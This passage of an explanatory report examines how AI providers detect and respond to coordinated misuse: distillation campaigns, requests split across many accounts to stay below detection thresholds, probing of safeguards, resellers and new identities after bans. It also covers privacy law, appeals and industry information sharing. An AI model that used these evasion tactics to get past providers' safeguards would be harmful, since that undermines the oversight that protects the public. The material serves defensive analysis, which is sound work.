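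Both systems assume that participants report honestly, which an attacker has no reason to do. An AI provider would therefore have to create the reports itself as requests arrive, rather than rely on software its customers control. This again requires some trust in the provider's code. These methods fit best where approved customers hold their own records and the provider runs the software that reads them. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali proposes supporting such checks with confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a machine, and remote attestation, which proves what software is running there. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

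### Small campaigns below the threshold

Clio, noisy counts with a release threshold, and STAR all protect people by hiding any pattern that fewer than k accounts share. This also hides small campaigns, which these methods cannot distinguish from rare private concerns. If k is 100, campaign A's 40 accounts stay hidden. Campaign B's 500 accounts would be visible if they all shared one pattern, but not if they were split evenly across ten parts of the task, because each part would have only 50 accounts.

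Lowering k exposes a lot of ordinary activity. If the invented provider's patterns follow Zipf's law, about 6,000 of them appear at least 1,000 times a day, 60,000 appear at least 100 times and 300,000 appear at least 20 times. Most of those extra patterns are the specialised requests of small groups, such as a hospital department or the members of one union.

A threshold also protects customers only as well as the provider can count separate people. A company with 300 accounts can exceed k = 100 on its own, and an analyst would then see the template for its unannounced product. Counting linked accounts as one customer fixes that, but if the provider correctly links campaign B's accounts, the campaign also counts as one customer and falls below the threshold, so the analyst doesn't see it. Someone could also use fake accounts to test whether a real customer has submitted a suspected secret,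 by adding k − 1 reports of it and seeing whether it appears.

A provider could soften the trade-off by setting k by subject. It could use 200 for general traffic and 5 for the few topics where a handful of answers could do grave harm, and tell customers that it does so. It could also use software to check groups too small for people to review directly, such as 20 accounts, and pass on only the patterns flagged as harmful. Each false positive, however, would expose an honest group's requests to a human reader.

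### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including coded records that someone can still trace back to them. A keyed hash attached to an account is therefore usually still personal data.

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis. For abuse detection, the most likely one is "legitimate interests" in Article 6. The provider must have a genuine purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The regulation's introductory text names fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so the purpose is rarely in doubt. Necessity is harder to show. If fingerprints would find a campaign as well as stored text does, the provider will struggle to justify keeping everyone's text.

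Article 5 also sets a purpose limitation, which means that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Using billing details to link fraudulent accounts is probably compatible with taking payment, while using them to profile customers for marketing would need a separate justification. Reusing flagged text to improve detection is less clearly compatible. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* states that the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, so a customer's conversation that was flagged by mistake may end up in the training data.

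Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for businesses that use its API, meaning that it handles personal data on the customer's behalf. A processor that decides why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, with its own duties to the people whose data it is. Comparing different customers' prompts to protect the provider's platform seems to make the provider a controller, so the contract should cover this use explicitly.

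Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. The right does not extend to companies, so a ban on a corporation's account normally would not qualify. A ban on a freelance programmer who depends on the service could well have a significant enough effect to qualify.

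In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A provider can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee who doesn't look at the evidence approve every ban the detector recommends.

This conflicts with zero retention. Customers want a guarantee that no employee of the provider will read their text, but a reviewer who sees only an alert's category and severity has little to review. OpenAI lets customers who appeal choose to share the relevant content. This is probably the best available solution, though it requires people to give up some privacy to challenge a mistake. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, in November 2025, so a provider should check the text in force before designing this step.

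### The hidden marker in Claude Code

A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how badly customers can react when a company collects even minor data. At the end of June, an independent developer known as Thereallo reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a function that altered the line giving the model the current date. According to Malwarebytes, a security company, the function turned that line into a hidden marker for Anthropic's servers, depending on the computer's time zone and the address to which the program sent its requests. The line still looked like an ordinary date to a developer reading the logs.

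According to it-daily, an Anthropic developer confirmed the finding on X and called it an experiment from March. Its stated purpose was to stop unauthorised resellers and protect the models from distillation. The distillation campaigns had shown that both problems were real. But the date in Malwarebytes' example is 30 June, which suggests the experiment was still in customers' software three months later.

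Some sources then described the case in stronger terms. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to serious privacy and surveillance concerns, although an AI system wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view. Schmalbach, a developer who examined the code, confirmed the mechanism but would not call it proven spyware. He called it "covert route fingerprinting" and objected mainly that punctuation in an innocent-looking sentence carried information about the user's connection.

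A time zone reveals little about a person, and websites routinely read it. Anthropic's secrecy about the marker is harder to defend. The GDPR requires companies to tell people what data they collect and why, and the EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent to read information from someone's device unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service they asked for. Anthropic could argue that it needed the marker for security, but it would have to explain why a disclosed one would not have worked.

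The signal is also weak on its own. Suppose 5,000 of the invented provider's accounts belong to resellers, and 80 percent of those carry a marker like this. Suppose 1 percent of the other 995,000 accounts also carry it, because their owners travel, work for Chinese companies or route requests through an employer's gateway. The marker would then appear on 4,000 resellers' accounts and 9,950 honest ones, so only 29 percent of the accounts it flagged would belong to resellers. It would mostly flag honest people with some connection to China.

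A provider can disclose that its software sends the time zone and connection route for abuse detection without revealing how much weight it gives them. Providers have a reason to keep such signals secret, since actors can change whatever they know is being measured, and some resellers would hide both. But Anthropic's marker stopped being secret anyway, as soon as one developer read the code.

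## Acting on an alarm and sharing findings

After an alarm, a provider must decide what to do about a list of accounts that may belong to one campaign. Acting on the wrong accounts harms honest customers, while missing some of the right ones when it acts warns the actor behind the campaign, who can then change tactics.

### From alarm to decision

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's steps in order: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen the safeguards and share the findings. Other providers can follow a similar order, but they should save the evidence before investigating, because ordinary logs may expire within 30 days.

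For each account in the group, the provider should copy the relevant requests and answers, the scores, the links with their dates, and the detector version. For a fine-tuning job, it should also keep the training file and the tuned model. The copy should cover only the accounts in the alarm and have its own deletion date in case the alarm is false.

A reviewer then has to judge separately whether the accounts belong to one actor and whether their activity is harmful. For example, a software company with 300 accounts is a single actor doing nothing wrong. A group that contains an attacker may also contain 40 students on the same network, so the reviewer should be able to remove individual accounts from the group before anyone acts on it.

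The response can depend on how sure the reviewer is. In this example, the 2 and 90 percent levels come from the costs assumed earlier for a review and a ban. The other levels are invented.

| Response | Minimum probability of misuse | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the group more closely | 2% | Some privacy |
| Limit the group's total requests | 20% | Slower work |
| Ask for proof of identity | 40% | Time and personal data, or access if they have no documents |
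| Withhold a fine-tuned model | 50% | A delayed product |
| Suspend the accounts | 90% | Possibly the whole business |

The provider should lower these levels where the possible harm is greater. If the next answer could supply a necessary part of a biological weapon, the provider should withhold that answer immediately and decide about the account later.

A request limit has to apply to the whole group, because campaign B's accounts send only ten requests each. A shared limit of 500 a day would cut the campaign's traffic by 90 percent and give the reviewer more time.

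A provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model even after releasing it. If it links campaign A's accounts a week late, it can still switch off the two models that passed the checks, although it cannot take back answers they have already given.

The provider also has to decide how much to tell the customer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with some safeguards that users could not see. It later apologized and called this "the wrong tradeoff", as quoted by the programmer and AI writer Willison (2026). Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request.

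In one case of probing described in Anthropic's September report, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests to find which techniques got past the safeguards, then used those in a larger campaign. A provider can reasonably tell customers that a restriction exists and how to contest it without naming the signal that triggered it.

### Appeals and feedback

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover many kinds of violation, so they are a poor measure of how many coordinated campaigns the company stopped.

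In the earlier period, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent of those appealed. If the appeals were a representative sample, about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans would have been wrong. The true number may be much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers rejected valid appeals.

After suspending a group of accounts, a provider should let each one appeal separately, since it may have linked one by mistake. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal and examine the evidence for the link as well as the account's own requests. According to Anthropic's help pages, banned users have to log in to reach the appeal form, and those with consumer accounts can still export their data.

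The provider should record each alarm's outcome in the detector's records as misuse, one actor doing nothing harmful, accounts wrongly linked, or unresolved. Confirmed results improve the likelihood ratios used to link accounts. The provider shouldn't count an account as misuse just because nobody appealed, since an honest customer may have moved to a competitor instead.

A provider that improves its detector using only the alarms it raises learns nothing about the campaigns it misses. The hypothetical provider could reserve 10 of its 150 monthly reviews for groups just below the alarm threshold, since groups chosen at random would almost never contain a campaign.

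### Banning one account or the whole group

An actor can cheaply replace accounts that are banned one at a time. Suppose the provider bans 20 of campaign B's 500 accounts a day and replacements cost $10 each. The actor can keep the campaign at full size for $200 a day, and it learns a little from each ban about what to avoid. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts involved.

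Banning all of an operator's known accounts may not keep it out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had associated with a platform that gave virologists in excluded countries covert access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks involved. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

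A provider should therefore keep the campaign's fingerprints after a ban and compare new accounts with them. In a separate case, Anthropic investigated an account that had helped draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's operator had logged in through proxies shared with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

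Delaying a ban can reveal more of the group. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running and saw the operators redirect nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic would have missed that evidence about who was behind the campaign and what they wanted if it had banned the accounts immediately.

If the provider waits to ban accounts, the actor keeps getting answers. Suppose the provider has identified 200 of campaign B's 500 accounts and is finding 60 more a day. It needs five more days to find the rest, during which the campaign can send another 25,000 requests. But if the provider bans the first 200 immediately, the other 300 stay active, and the actor may change how it uses them before the provider links them to the campaign.

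One compromise is to leave the accounts open but refuse the most dangerous requests. This is easier with fine-tuning, because the provider can delay releasing suspicious models for a few days while it watches the accounts. Either way, the provider should set a deadline for the observation and decide in advance what would end it early.

A provider should immediately disable a stolen API key and tell its owner, because someone else is paying for the attacker's requests. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reported in November on attackers who take over companies' access to AI services. The provider can continue investigating from saved records after disabling the key.

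### What Anthropic's countermeasures achieved

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built distillation classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for detecting coordinated accounts. It also tightened checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that actors most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. In April, it introduced identity checks for a "small number of cases", as Biometric Update reported in *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

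By October, Anthropic had early evidence that its newer methods had cut distillers' harvest of model reasoning by around 90 to 99 percent, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

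A Chinese news summary by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defence:

- **Restricted access to reasoning.** On several models, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's encrypted reasoning.
- **A two-stage classifier.** It blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.
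- **A cost for repeated attempts.** Persistent accounts get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the first restriction started with new accounts because distillation abuse was most concentrated there. The restriction covers both direct customers and those who come through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so an actor cannot avoid it by switching between them. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it later, which makes it harder for a banned actor to continue from a new account.

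The reported reduction is large enough that the defences probably had a real effect. However, Anthropic can count extraction only by distillers it recognises, so a campaign that became better at hiding would also appear as a reduction. A 99 percent reduction in reasoning also does not make the stolen data 99 percent less useful. In Anthropic's test, reported by 许, a model distilled from full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, and one distilled from summaries still scored 71.8 percent.

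The figure does not show that Anthropic reduced safety removal by a similar amount. Distillers want the model's hidden reasoning, which most customers can do without, so the provider can protect it with fairly little disruption. An actor with a decomposed request wants the same ordinary answers that honest customers pay for. The actor may also need only a small number of them. If a provider cut campaign B's 5,000 daily answers by 99 percent, the campaign would still get 50 a day, which may be enough for the whole task.

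The measures aimed at accounts are more relevant because usage limits, identity checks and charges for blocked requests make repeated attempts harder or more expensive, whatever the actor's goal. They also affect honest customers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of requests, the invented provider would block, and charge for, about 100,000 honest requests a day. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to change their software, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

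Some actors move to a model with weaker protection. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities after the safeguards interfered, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. A fall in abuse of one model is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than a fall across all of a provider's models.

### The price of a new identity

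A price on new accounts deters large campaigns more than small ones. The table gives the cost at different prices for three cases: campaign B with 500 accounts that all survive, campaign B over a month if every account lasts only ten days, and a small task that needs 15 accounts.

| Price per account | 500 accounts | 500 accounts, replaced twice | 15 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $500 | $1,500 | $15 |
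| $10 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $150 |
| $40 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $600 |
| $200 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $3,000 |

Faster detection multiplies the cost, because the actor has to buy replacements more often.

The actual prices of accounts are hard to establish. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found a vendor asking $40 for a newly created account on an AI video service, but the vendor had a history of cheating customers, so this is only an asking price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a supply chain of account farms, phone-verification platforms and identity brokers, so an actor can also pay to get past some of the checks.

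Free credit can be worth more than an account costs. Okta investigated a reseller that sold access to Claude for 5 to 15 percent of the official price. The reseller said it used accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new cloud customers. If 500 accounts cost $40 each and each came with $100 of credit, an actor would spend $20,000 and receive $50,000 worth of service. Withholding credit until a customer has a payment history would remove much of this incentive.

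An actor who buys from a reseller may not need to open any accounts. The reseller spreads the cost of its accounts over all its customers, and the reseller Okta investigated had 881 customers. Tom's Hardware reports that such networks keep their prices low partly by using stolen credentials and selling customers' prompts and answers as training data. A higher price for new accounts would still raise the reseller's costs, but each actor would pay only a small part of the increase.

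Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up. Passkeys are login credentials tied to a device, so they are difficult to create in bulk. Okta had not seen them used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked, but it sells the technology, and few fraudsters may have needed to try. Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with short-lived access tokens, which would reduce the resale value of stolen credentials.

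### The burden on honest users

Requiring proof of identity is the strictest way to make opening many accounts harder. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, and sometimes a live selfie. A company must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside firm, holds the images. Users whose verification fails can try again several times and then ask for help.

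Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital identity cards as proof of identity. These rules make forgery harder, but they can exclude a refugee with temporary papers, someone whose passport has expired, or a person without a camera phone. If 3 percent of honest customers could not pass, checking all 1 million of the invented provider's accounts would lock out about 30,000 honest customers. Checking only the 2 percent of accounts with signs of abuse would lock out about 600, still more than the number of accounts in campaign B.

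A provider can reduce this harm by accepting alternatives to the document, such as a university vouching for a student or a long payment history. It could also let customers who can't verify themselves keep ordinary access, and reserve the most dangerous subjects for verified users. Anthropic similarly argues that in advanced biology, only programmes for trusted users can safely provide the most capable help.

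People in excluded regions have a different problem, because a valid passport may confirm that they are not allowed to use the service. Anthropic can require an identity check when an account seems to operate from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. gogoduck912 writes in an online guide to relays that OpenAI cut off API access from mainland China in July 2024 and that Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025.

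These restrictions lead people with no harmful intent to use resellers. In November, *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reported that Russians were overpaying for Claude accounts that might not work. A programmer in Moscow may share a pool of accounts with a distillation campaign, which gives the campaign cover and makes the programmer look suspicious. Reseller traffic is therefore good evidence that someone has broken the regional rules, but poor evidence that they want a model without safeguards. The provider should record the two as separate findings.

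### Campaigns that cross companies

If campaign B split its 500 accounts equally among five providers, each provider would have only 100 accounts to link and 1,000 requests a day to examine. The activity may also go through a cloud company or a relay, and each party sees a different part of it.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer selling directly | Requests, payments and account details | Activity at other developers |
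| Cloud company reselling a model | Its customer's identity and bills | The developer's direct customers |
| Relay or aggregator | Requests from each of its users | The developer's evidence on other accounts |
| Identity company | Sign-up attempts at several services | Requests to the model |

Actors already use these gaps. The biology platform that Anthropic banned sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversations, suggested replies and images. In both cases, what Anthropic knew could have helped another provider.

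The main organisation for sharing such information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as suspected actors and their technical traces, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary and limited to member companies, so a reseller or small provider outside the forum receives nothing through the agreement. The agreement is intended for serious risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

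Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the forum to share information about distillation. Companies also exchange information directly. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners who had seen the same actors helped confirm some of its February attributions. After the dating-app case, it gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had avoided store review.

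Notifying another company does not guarantee that it will act. Okta notified Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, which provides web hosting protection, about the resellers it had found. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one site but, by 16 July, had declined to act against a related one. There appear to be no public figures on how many campaigns these exchanges have helped stop.

### Legal limits on joint action

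Competition law matters because the companies that would share findings are rivals. Telling a competitor about a fraudulent network is much easier to defend than discussing prices or agreeing which customers to refuse. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a request pattern linked to safety removal may not always count as a cyber threat, so that statement may not cover every case.

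*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed US law to keep antitrust rules from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

That debate became much more heated in autumn 2026, but mostly over whether AI companies could agree to slow development. In September, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the companies of coordinating such a slowdown. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covered the US government's hostile response to their request for a broad exemption to allow one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*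 (2026) asked its contributors whether such an agreement needed special protection at all. Sharing evidence about attackers is far narrower than agreeing to slow down, but company lawyers may become more cautious about both.

Data protection law also applies to shared account details and network addresses, so a provider should send only what the recipient needs. A useful record might contain a keyed fingerprint of the repeated template, the relevant addresses, the dates, the provider's confidence and an expiry date. Companies can compare the fingerprints only if they use the same method and key. If each company holds a different part of a split request, comparing fingerprints will not help. The companies would have to compare the meaning of their customers' requests, which is far more intrusive.

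Each company that receives a flag should investigate it before banning the customer. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag 0.1 percent of honest customers, and all five automatically ban anyone the others flag. If their errors are independent, an honest customer who uses all five has about a 0.5 percent chance of losing access to every one of them. Separate investigations reduce that risk and make it harder to argue that competitors agreed to boycott a customer.
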